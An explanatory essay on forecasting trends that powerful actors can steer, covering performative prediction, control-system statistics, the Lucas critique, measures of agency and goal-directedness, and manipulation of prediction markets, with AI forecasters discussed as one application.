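# Forecasting outcomes that powerful actors can steer

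## What it means for a trend to be steered

The most common way to forecast is extrapolation, which means assuming that a past pattern or frequency will continue. A steered trend is a regular pattern that lasts because a controlling actor keeps it going and could stop. A controlling actor is a person or organisation, such as a trader, company or government, whose own choices can largely decide the outcome. An unsteered trend is a regular pattern that no single actor maintains and that a forecaster can only discover. It may last, for example, because many people keep doing roughly what they did before.

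Suppose a country's bicycle sales and lithium output both start at an index value of 100 and grow by 10% a year, to 110, 121, 133 and 146. Several hundred thousand households buy the bicycles, each deciding for itself. The lithium comes from a single mining company, whose board sets the next year's output target every December, 10% above the last one. Extrapolation gives 161 for both in the following year.

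A forecaster has decent reasons to treat the two series alike. Their numbers are identical, so any method that uses only the numbers must give the same forecast for both. The board has raised its target every time so far, so the record contains no example of a stop. In most years, treating the series alike doesn't make the forecast worse. The lithium series may even be easier to predict, because a company can run extra shifts to hit its target, while household demand fluctuates.

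Bicycle sales and lithium output differ in how their growth can end. If one household in a hundred decides against a bicycle, sales fall short by about 1%. Growth stops altogether only if many households change their minds together. A recession can cause that, but it usually shows up in other statistics too. In contrast, a handful of directors can stop growth in lithium output by voting to hold production at 146. The forecast of 161 is then 10% too high, and nothing in the earlier output figures indicated the change. The vote is a turning point, the moment when the controlling actor changes course and the past pattern breaks. A forecaster might have found hints of it, such as a cancelled order for trucks or a chairman's remark about low prices, but only by looking at the company as well as its output.

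### AI forecasters and how to score them

An AI forecaster is a system that assigns probabilities to future events, usually using a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text). AI forecasters mostly attempt judgmental forecasting, which involves reading and weighing evidence as a human analyst does, rather than statistical forecasting, which fits models to past data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes human judgment as particularly valuable where data are too scarce for a statistical model or fail to capture the dynamics that matter. A board's vote is a fair example of such dynamics.

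*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. It searches news sources, uses a supervising program to reconcile several separate forecasts of the same event, and then statistically corrects the result for known biases of language models. On one public benchmark it equalled the best human forecasters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives the main reason for having a machine read text, which is that a policy announcement or a company filing can change the outlook before any effect appears in numerical data.

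Forecasters of all kinds rely on base rates, which are the frequencies of outcomes in comparable past cases. If mining boards with a growth target raised it in 80 of 100 past years, the base rate for a raise is 80%. The persistence forecast is even cruder, predicting that the last decision or value will repeat.

Forecasts in this field are often judged by their calibration and their Brier score. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), which compares language models on prediction-market questions, reports that the gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes varied with the model and the subject. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a batch of forecasts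 is the average, and lower is better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A forecaster can get a respectable score on a steered trend almost entirely from the years when nothing changes. Suppose that each December a forecaster gives a 90% probability that the mining company's board will raise its target. The board raises it for four years and holds it in the fifth. Each correct forecast adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the miss adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.85 ÷ 5 = 0.17. That is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, even though the forecaster missed the only year in which anything changed. Saying 80% every year would have been perfectly calibrated over the five years and scored 0.16, but it would also have given no warning of the change. A forecaster who said 90% for four years and 30%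 in the fifth would have scored 0.026.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. This argument assumes that *q* is fixed. If announcing *p* changes the chance of the event, an honest forecast may no longer minimize the expected penalty.

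### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the simplest case, an actor steers the outcome. For example, a landlord raises the rent by 3% every January. A tenant who expects another 3% next January is extrapolating, and that expectation doesn't influence the increase. The forecast will be right for as long as the landlord keeps raising the rent by 3% each year.

Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome without anyone intending it to. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a certain route. Drivers switch to that route and fill it up. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a case in which a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher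 payments then cause the default, which the bank did not want. Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts.

In another kind of case, an actor uses a forecast to change the outcome. A concert promoter, for example, announces that tickets will probably sell out by Friday so that people who believe this will buy at once. The actor can also use a forecast made by someone else. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients are likely to be readmitted and give those patients extra care after they go home. A patient who knows this may exaggerate symptoms to get a high-risk rating and the extra care.

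One way to tell these situations apart is to imagine that the forecast had been kept secret. The rent would still have gone up, the quiet road would have stayed quiet, and the promoter would have lost the sales that the announcement was meant to produce. A forecaster therefore needs to know the landlord's plans in the first case, how drivers respond to a traffic map in the second, and both what the promoter wants and how far the public believes the promoter in the third.

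Real cases often mix them. The mining company sets its own output, publishes guidance that battery makers plan around, and may word that guidance to deter a rival from opening a mine. Online platforms mix them routinely. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a service can predict accurately by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicted, and that no one can tell which it did from its accuracy alone.

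Police departments in many American cities have used software to predict where crime will be high, and they send extra patrols there. More officers record more offences, so the recorded crime rate rises even if the amount of crime does not. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes this effect on the measurement from an effect on the thing measured. The distinction also matters for steering, because an actor who controls how an outcome is recorded can sometimes decide a forecasting question without changing the underlying facts.

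### Morgenstern, Merton and Soros

Doubts about forecasting people who can react are about a century old. In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold forecasts based on three curves, for speculation, business and money. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, spent time at Harvard and in 1928 published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. According to *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010), he argued that economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the processes behind business cycles lacked the regularity that prediction needs. He also argued that people who heard a forecast would react in ways that made it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars.

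Morgenstern illustrated the last strand with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, including what the other guesses about him. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes his description of "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". The example involves two deliberate actors, but Morgenstern applied it to an entire economy, where most people are not trying to outwit the forecaster. He also claimed too much, because a reaction can confirm a forecast as well as spoil it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true after people respond to it, if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

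At least one working forecaster shared this worry. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominquez relates a story that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Harvard service noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no cause for one in current business conditions, and he feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could do harm. The story is third-hand, but it shows a forecaster weighing the effects of publication against what the charts indicated.

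The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the opposite of Morgenstern's case the self-fulfilling prophecy. He defined it as a false account of a situation that prompts behaviour which makes the account true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Afterwards the prophet can cite the bank's ruin as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentioned self-defeating prophecies only in a footnote.

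Merton's main application comes closer to steering than his bank example does. White trade unionists of the time justified excluding Black workers from unions by saying that they broke strikes. Merton replied that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because men shut out of union jobs took work from employers whose workers were on strike. As evidence, he cited industries where unions had admitted Black workers in recent decades and strikebreaking by them had virtually disappeared. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier record would have mistaken the result of a policy for a fact about a group of people, and their forecast would have failed as soon as the policy changed.

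Such mistakes are hard to catch from outside. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, observes that a belief that makes itself true looks much like one that merely reflects the truth, since a bank can fail because depositors expect it to or because it really is insolvent. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the result would have been different had people believed something else, which nobody can observe.

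The investor George Soros gave the two-way influence between what people expect and what happens the name used in financial markets, reflexivity. He credited Merton, Keynes and the philosopher Karl Popper, among others, with earlier versions of the idea. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, holds that people think both to understand the world (the cognitive function) and to change it to their advantage (the manipulative function), and that each function disturbs the other when both operate at once. Saying "I love you", unlike saying "It is raining", may change the feelings of both people and therefore whether the statement is true. In markets, Soros argues, a mistaken belief can push prices in a direction that seems to confirm it, until the process reverses at a moment he considers inherently unpredictable.

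Soros made intention part of the account and chose the word "manipulative" to stress it. He also warned that results seldom match intentions, because people act on imperfect knowledge. That warning applies to controlling actors too. A forecaster who knew exactly what the mining board wanted would still have to allow for strikes, floods and bad geology.

### Whether to start with the actor

None of the three writers settled what a working forecaster should do, although the Harvard group had already tried one answer. According to *Futures Past* (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, 2020), after the group's index failed in the early 1920s, its members increasingly set the index aside and based their forecasts on the plans and expectations of manufacturers, Federal Reserve officials and other bankers. Lenel (2018), in *Mapping the Future*, traces how this exchange of information influenced the surveys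 that American companies used for forecasting in the 1930s. The Harvard service still failed to foresee the crash of October 1929 and closed in the aftermath of the Depression. That is only weak evidence against asking the people in charge about their plans, because nobody planned or controlled the crash.

Forecasters now tend to look at past patterns before considering who can steer the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasters, includes instructions to set the base rate before considering the actors and their incentives, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story, such as a theory about what a chief executive secretly wants, does not dominate the forecast. Base rates also already include the results of past decisions, whether or not the forecaster knows who made them. Reading more does not always help either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*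 cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

In the mining board's fifth December, however, the base rate was no help, and the useful evidence, if there was any, concerned the directors. A forecaster who studied them might see the change coming, but might also read too much into a chairman's remark and predict several turning points that never arrive, with a penalty of 0.81 for each. It is therefore unclear whether a forecaster should first identify the controlling actor and work out what that actor intends, or can forecast just as well without doing so.

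## When data can show that a trend is being steered

A forecaster can learn who is behind a trend by studying the trend itself only if the available data make it possible, in principle, to tell which of two explanations is true. This condition is called identification. If both explanations predict exactly the same figures, the forecaster needs a different kind of evidence.

### Three series with the same calm years

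Suppose that series A and series B both start at 100. Series A is unsteered. Each year it moves up by 2 from wherever it stood the year before, plus or minus a random shock:

A this year = A last year + 2 + shock

Series B has a controlling actor, who starts with a target of 100, raises it by 2 every year, and corrects any deviation within a year:

B this year = target this year + shock

While the shocks are close to zero, both series run 102, 104 and so on. In the third year an accident takes 5 off each of them, leaving both at 101 instead of 106. Series A then grows by 2 a year from the lower level and stays 5 below where it would have been. The actor controlling series B brings it back to the target of 108 the next year, so B grows by 7 that year.

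| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (shock of −5) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsteered drift | 100 | 102 | 104 | 101 | 103 | 105 |
| B: steered towards a target | 100 | 102 | 104 | 101 | 108 | 110 |
| C: unsteered, returns to its trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 101 | 108 | 110 |

Small shocks would eventually let a forecaster tell A from B too. If a typical yearly shock is about 1 in size, B stays about 1 away from its line, while the shocks to A accumulate. Independent shocks accumulate with the square root of time, so after 25 years A is typically about 5 away. But a forecaster seldom has 25 years of data from a single policy.

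A series can rebound as B does without anyone steering it, so the rebound doesn't show that the controlling actor was at work. Suppose series C is a region's average wheat yield, which rises by 2 a year as thousands of farmers switch to better seed. Hail takes 5 off one harvest, but the next summer is normal and the yield returns to where it would have been without the hail. C's figures are identical to B's, although nobody acted to correct the drop.

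A lasting shock doesn't show that a trend is uncontrolled, either. The landlord with the yearly 3% increases controls the rent completely. But if a tribunal orders a one-off cut, the landlord may add 3% to the lower figure the next January, and the rent then behaves like series A. Whether a shock persists depends on whether the controlling actor is targeting a level or a growth rate.

A lasting disturbance is more informative than a passing one. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, contrasts a control system, such as a thermostat, with a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes steadily on the ball, it comes to rest off centre, because the bowl pushes back only while the ball is out of place. In a steady draught, a good thermostat keeps adding heat until the room is back at its setting. Suppose a new pest takes 5 off the wheat harvest every year from the third year on.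 Series C runs 101, 103, 105 and stays 5 below its old path. If series B has a lasting loss of the same size, its controlling actor makes up for it, and B runs 101, 108, 110.

The forecaster must know from another source that the disturbance lasted. Even then, a single actor may not have caused the recovery. For example, when a large mine closes for good, the price of ore rises, and dozens of rival mines may each dig more until total output is close to its old level.

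### Friedman's thermostat

When an actor controls an outcome well, the outcome doesn't visibly move with the instrument, which is whatever the actor adjusts to steer it. Checking whether the two move together can therefore miss the steering.

Take a room whose temperature *P* equals the outdoor temperature *D* plus the degrees of heat *O* that a furnace adds:

*P* = *O* + *D*

A perfect thermostat with the setting *R* adds just enough heat to make up the difference:

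*O* = *R* − *D*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *P* = *R* − *D* + *D* = *R*. With a setting of 20 degrees and outdoor temperatures of 0, 5 and 10, the furnace adds 20, 15 and 10, so the room is always at 20. Only the furnace keeps the room warm, but the room is no warmer on days when the furnace works harder, and no colder on cold days. The only visible relationship is between the furnace and the weather, with the furnace adding one more degree for each degree the outdoor temperature falls.

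Kennaway simulated a slightly imperfect controller, which cannot detect the disturbance and responds only to the gap between the setting and the actual value. Its output changes at a rate proportional to that gap:

d*O*/d*t* = *k*(*R* − *P*)

Over 1,000 simulated seconds with a randomly varying disturbance, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable and −0.999 with the disturbance. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that causally connected variables will be correlated, an assumption statisticians call faithfulness. Control systems violate it, and Kennaway found that running the simulation longer or changing the controller's settings did not produce the missing correlation.

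The problem is called Friedman's thermostat because Milton Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat. Afterwards, he wrote, it resembled a room with a fairly good one, "set to a gradually declining temperature". He thought the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was steering inflation down. To do so, the Fed had to offset changes in the velocity of money, the rate at which money changes hands. It held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, then let money grow by 7.5% a year when velocity fell. Inflation stayed relatively low and stable throughout. Anyone who compared only money and prices would have seen money growth more than double with little effect on inflation, and might have concluded that money doesn't matter.

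The statistical lesson comes from the economist Nick Rowe, not from Friedman's article. Rowe's blog post, which The American Prospect excerpted, imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road go up and down, but the speed stays the same. In a passage that Durusau reproduces, Rowe adds that more elaborate statistics don't help the passenger. Any remaining changes in speed come from the driver's misjudgements, so analysing them measures those misjudgements and not the effect of the pedal.

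The connection reappears when the controller reaches a limit. On a very steep hill, the driver pushes the pedal to the floor and the car slows anyway. Rowe argues, in the excerpt in Club Troppo's *Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012), that this confirms the pedal works, because the driver was evidently pressing it to prevent the slowdown. In his metaphor, the driver on the steep hill is a central bank that has cut interest rates to zero and can go no further. Such an episode also gives a forecaster some idea of how large a shock the controller can absorb.

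The correlation between the instrument and the outcome also returns when the target moves. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the target and the disturbance both varied at random. The instrument's correlation with the outcome was 0.718, and the target's was 0.998, so an outsider who could see the target would need almost no other information to predict the outcome. But the target is inside the controller, and Kennaway notes that it may be difficult to discover.

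An outsider can look for signs that something is counteracting disturbances to the trend. Kennaway describes a procedure for this called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The investigator disturbs something that ought to affect the outcome and, if the outcome barely moves, searches for whatever changed to cancel the disturbance. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to cope with, or there is no control to observe. Forecasters can rarely disturb a company or a government on purpose, but they can use strikes, storms and price shocks as disturbances instead.

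Identifying what counteracted a change doesn't reveal what the controller was responding to. Kennaway points out that a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who found the furnace but not the thermostat might conclude that the furnace can detect candles.

### The Lucas critique

Suppose a forecaster has established that series B is steered and has measured how it reacts to shocks, finding that a loss of 5 in one year brings 5 of extra growth in the next. Even if that measurement is accurate, it can suddenly go out of date. If a new manager instead adds 2 to the previous year's figure, the same loss brings no extra growth, and series B behaves like series A.

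Robert Lucas, an American economist, made a general argument of this kind in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time compared policies using large statistical models of the economy. These models relied on relationships estimated from past data, including one between higher inflation and lower unemployment. Lucas argued that such relationships reflect the decisions of households and firms, and that people decide differently when policy changes. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore fail under another. For example, a government might conclude from past data that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Once workers and employers expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages, and it no longer lowers unemployment.

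Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice, and Lucas limited the claim. In a passage that Wikipedia reproduces, he described the problem as "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. He considered it fundamental for comparing policies, however well a model had forecast in the past. Keynesian economists, whose models were his target, tried to test for the effects of changed policies and changed behaviour. They also questioned whether the critique could explain why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. By the 1990s econometricians routinely mentioned the critique, often to say it did not apply to their work.

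Friedman's history of the Fed fits the limited version. He judged its record poor for about seven decades and good from the mid-1980s, when central banks in several countries improved at about the same time. He attributed this mainly to a change in their goals. Assuming that the Fed would carry on as before would have worked in most years but failed badly around 1985. By then, decades of data on inflation under the old policy were a poor guide to inflation under the new one.

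### How far a platform can steer its users

The thermostat and the Lucas critique both suggest that outsiders can learn little from records alone. A more encouraging result comes from Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*. They ask when an auditor who cannot run experiments can still measure an online platform's influence on its users, and they treat the platform as a controller. In their model *x*ₜ is what users consume in week *t*, and *u*ₜ is the platform's action, such as the number of videos of some type that it recommends:

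*x*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁) + *g*(*u*ₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

*u*ₜ = *h*(*x*ₜ) + *r*(*u*ₜ₋₁)

In the first equation, this week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and an outside shock, ξ, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to videos about cryptocurrency. In the second, the platform bases its recommendations on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations, with no random term. That is realistic for an algorithm, but it rules out the usual statistical methods, which need cases where the platform acted differently in the same circumstances.

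Cheng and colleagues define steerability as the difference in average consumption that results if the platform takes the action *u*′ instead of *u*:

*S*(*u*, *u*′) = E[*x*ₜ | do(*u*ₜ₋₁ = *u*′)] − E[*x*ₜ | do(*u*ₜ₋₁ = *u*)]

Here E stands for an average, and "do" means that someone imposes the action, as opposed to merely observing it. (Related work on performative power uses this sort of influence to measure how powerful a firm is.)

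A made-up case shows what the auditor is up against. Let *x* be the hours that a viewer spends on cooking videos and *u* the number of cooking videos recommended, both counted as departures from normal. The true relationships are:

*x*ₜ = 0.6*x*ₜ₋₁ + 0.2*u*ₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

*u*ₜ = *x*ₜ + 0.5*u*ₜ₋₁

The auditor wants to estimate the effect of one extra recommendation, which is 0.2 hours of viewing the following week. Suppose everything is normal until week 2, when a television contest leads one viewer to watch 10 extra hours of cooking videos. The platform responds with 10 extra recommendations. In week 3 the viewer watches 8 extra hours, 6 from habit and 2 from the recommendations. The auditor sees only the total and cannot tell whether habit accounts for 6 of those hours or all 8. Observing larger or smaller shocks in week 2 would not help, because recommendations always rise in proportion to viewing.

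A second viewer also has a shock of 10 hours in week 1 and gets 10 extra recommendations. By week 2 this viewer's extra viewing has fallen to 8 hours, and a new shock of 2 hours brings it back to 10. The platform recommends 15 extra videos, 10 because of this week's viewing and 5 carried over from last week. In week 3 the second viewer watches 6 + 3 = 9 extra hours. Both viewers watch the same amount in week 2, but the first gets 10 extra recommendations and the second gets 15. The 5 additional recommendations produce 1 additional hour of viewing, or 0.2 hours per recommendation.

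Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. Shocks in the two preceding time steps are enough to identify steerability, provided that the shocks can take any value and the platform is "responsive", which roughly means that changes in consumption affect the platform's later actions in enough different ways. In the example, the carry-over from week 1 makes the platform responsive. Without it, the second viewer would also have got 10 recommendations, and the auditor would have had nothing to compare. One shock can be enough if users' earlier histories happen to differ in useful ways, but the auditor can't count on that.

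The auditor needs less when the history is longer. If all the relationships are linear, as they are here, one shock can be enough. A shock of 10 in week 1 leads to 10, 8 and 7.4 hours of extra viewing in weeks 1, 2 and 3. Habit alone, with 80% of viewing carried over each week, would give the same figures for the first two weeks but 6.4 hours in week 3.

The auditor succeeds where Rowe's passenger fails because of timing. The shock reaches viewers before the platform can react, and the reaction takes another week to have any effect. Someone with only annual totals would miss these steps. Kennaway gives a similar electrical example, in which the voltage across a component completely determines the current through it, but measurements taken too far apart in time show no relationship between the two.

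The result also depends on the strong assumption that only the most recent step matters. Cheng and colleagues examined American avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the action and sales as the consumption. When they accounted for one earlier period of sales, they had data for every comparison they needed, but when they accounted for nine, the comparisons they needed for high prices were missing for about 26% of the data. Assuming a short memory makes the calculation possible, but the result will be inaccurate if older habits matter.

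Steerability is also only the ability to influence an outcome. A platform may have a large effect on how many cooking videos people watch without caring about the number.

### Whether a system is aiming at anything

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to tell whether a system is aiming at an outcome or only influencing it. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of just the right size can block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

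Their main illustration is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going right then succeeds only 30% of the time. Whether the mouse switches to going left shows whether it is adapting to the consequences of its choice.

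Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter provides cheese wherever the mouse goes, a mouse that wants cheese stops responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The full method tests every pair of variables this way, changing one while holding the rest fixed. It classifies a variable as a decision if the variable adapts to its own consequences, and as a goal if the decision adapts in order to affect it.

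A thermostat is not an agent by this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. Many steered trends work the same way. A pricing program or a contract formula can keep a trend going mechanically, and the controlling actor is whoever can rewrite the program or formula.

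The method needs experiments, but nobody can rearrange the lithium market to see how a mining board would respond. Forecasters can partly make up for this by studying past changes that the board knew about. If the board cut its output target when a new tax made extra output unprofitable, that suggests it sets output to make a profit, and that another such tax might end the trend.

The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues explain that if the model omits the true decision, the method may attach the label to something the decision affects. An analyst who overlooks a parent company could mistake its subsidiary for the controlling actor.

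Kenton and colleagues' test only classifies a system as an agent or not. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure of how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that direction a probability of 80%, and its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would get zero.

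In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for reaching a goal fell when they made the goal easier to reach. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, a company that hits its output target to within 1% in a year of strikes gives much better evidence of steering than one that merely grows. But nobody can calculate the score from observations alone, because it requires trying other behaviour in the same environment. A low score may also mean only that the analyst chose the wrong variable.

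Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. If the mouse wants cheese, for example, it might want this piece or any piece, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. They then add a second mouse, so that each has to reason about what the other will do, and argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. Two mining companies watching each other are in much the same position. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may still be useful in practice if analysts are open about their assumptions.

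Assuming that a board wants growth is useful for forecasting if it predicts the board's votes, whether or not the board "really" wants growth. But vague goals also cause practical problems. A board that wants 10% growth and a board that wants to keep a third of the market will set identical targets while the market grows by 10% a year, but they will behave quite differently once the market stalls, which is when the forecast matters most.

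### Evidence beyond the trend itself

Evidence distinguishes two explanations to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that a company's output is steered, like series B, or returns to its trend unaided, like series C. Output then rebounds after an accident. The odds remain even because a rebound is expected under both explanations. The forecaster then learns that the company paid for night shifts and chartered extra ships that year. If, to use invented figures, the chance of such spending is 80% for a company defending a target and 10% otherwise, the probability of steering rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Reactions to shocks are therefore most informative when the forecaster can see what the actor did as well as what happened to the outcome.

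Effort that uses resources is good evidence of steering, because a trend that recovers on its own doesn't need it. Kennaway doesn't count a nail as a control system, even though it holds things in place, because it uses no energy. Effort is the strongest evidence when it rises and falls to offset the disturbance, as the Fed's money growth did. It can still mislead, since the company might have chartered the ships to meet an old contract, with no target in mind.

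A forecaster can look up who has the legal authority to steer an outcome, even in calm years, when the outcome figures cannot distinguish the explanations. That authority also shows what the actor can change and how quickly. According to Friedman, the Fed directly controls only the volume of its own obligations. It can use these to set the growth of money from quarter to quarter, but prices take about two years to respond. An actor with authority may still use it badly or not at all. Friedman believed that central banks could have controlled inflation before the 1980s but failed because they pursued the wrong goals.

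Internal plans come closest to showing an actor's target. Some central banks publish their inflation targets, for example a range of 1% to 3%. Friedman observed that central banks without a published target controlled inflation about equally well, so an actor may be steering even if it hasn't announced a target. A company's target might appear in a budget, board minutes or an order for equipment. Such documents can reveal a turning point before it happens, which a record of past reactions cannot do. But outsiders rarely get to read them, and an actor may write its public plans to influence readers.

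## How actors engineer outcomes that others are forecasting

People besides the mining company's directors can decide a question about its lithium output. Suppose people are betting on a prediction market about whether the company will report output above 150 this year. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. The board can decide the result by choosing its output target. A large customer who holds contracts can place an extra order in November, big enough to lift output past 150. The company's accountants can count a January shipment in December's figures. A wealthy trader can buy contracts until the price reaches 90 cents, which makes high output look likely although the mines produce no more than before.

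An actor can make the decision being forecast, change the quantity that settles the question, control the official measurement, or move only the market price. People have done all four.

Users of two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, bet thousands of dollars on which words executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would say on a call with investors in October 2025. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, decided the outcome himself by reading out a list of the words at the end of the call. Euronews (2025) described the episode as a demonstration of the risks of outcome manipulation. A forecaster who had counted how often those words came up on earlier calls would have had a sound base rate but no warning that Armstrong would read out the list.

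Actors can most easily change the outcome of a question when it depends on a market price, because anyone with enough money can move a price a little. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) present evidence in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that holders of contracts on the price of Bitcoin traded Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds before the contracts settled.

Officials who compile statistics sometimes have a stake in the results. China's leaders have long judged local officials partly by economic growth, measured against targets announced in advance. In 2018 Changjiang Lyu, Kemin Wang, Frank Zhang and Xin Zhang reported that unusually many local governments announced growth that just met or slightly beat the target. That pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone falsified figures, because an official who is half a point short in October can order a new road, which raises real output,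 and a cautious official can set an easy target. But in January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, admitted that local governments there had faked fiscal figures between 2011 and 2014. A forecast of the published growth figure should probably stay close to the target, but this doesn't apply to a forecast of what a province really produced.

A trader can also move a contract's price without changing the outcome. In 2024 a French citizen bet $45 million on Donald Trump to win the American presidential election. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), the bet temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. It changed no votes directly, though some researchers suspect that election odds can influence voters. Nobody has shown that the bettor meant to mislead anyone. Trump won, so the bettor may have judged the race better than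 other traders.

### Why moving only the price usually fails

Suppose a well-informed trader thinks a contract is worth 60 cents, and a manipulator buys until it costs 70. The trader can then sell at 70 for an expected profit of 10 cents per contract, at the manipulator's expense, and these sales push the price back down. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make the price more accurate, because the manipulator's losses raise the rewards for being well informed, which leads more people to study the event.

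The older evidence that Dai and colleagues review mostly agrees. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran in 2006, the other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf concluded in 2008 that documented attempts to manipulate real markets had moved prices only briefly.

Much of the early research on these markets comes from venues that capped each person's bets. PredictIt, for example, had a limit of $3,500 per market in 2025, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. Smart and colleagues therefore simulated an election market to see what a very rich trader could do. The price, *m*, moves each round according to the balance of buying and selling:

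*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + λ(*D*ₜ ÷ *K*ₜ)

Here *D* is net demand, *K* is the total volume of orders and λ limits how far the price can move in one round. Each bettor also revises a personal estimate, *V*, of the state of public opinion:

*V*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *s*)(*M*ₜ − *b*) + *sV*ₜ

*M* is a noisy signal of true opinion, *b* is the bettor's bias, and *s* is stubbornness, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unbiased bettor who estimates 70% when the signals point to 50% starts with an error of 20 points. With a stubbornness of 0.3, about the average in the simulation, the error shrinks to 6 points after one round and about 2 after two. With a stubbornness of 0.9, it is still 16 points after two rounds, so a market of such bettors would be slow to correct a manipulated price.

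A rich trader with a biased view could shift the simulated price for a while, in proportion to the trader's budget times the size of the misjudgement. The shift was larger and lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or followed the market price. But the market corrected itself quickly over a wide range of settings.

Public opinion in this simulation moves at random, regardless of the price. The argument about the 60-cent contract similarly assumes that the contract is worth 60 cents whatever the manipulator does. If the manipulator can also bring about the event, the informed trader who sold at 70 cents may have to pay out $1.

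### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

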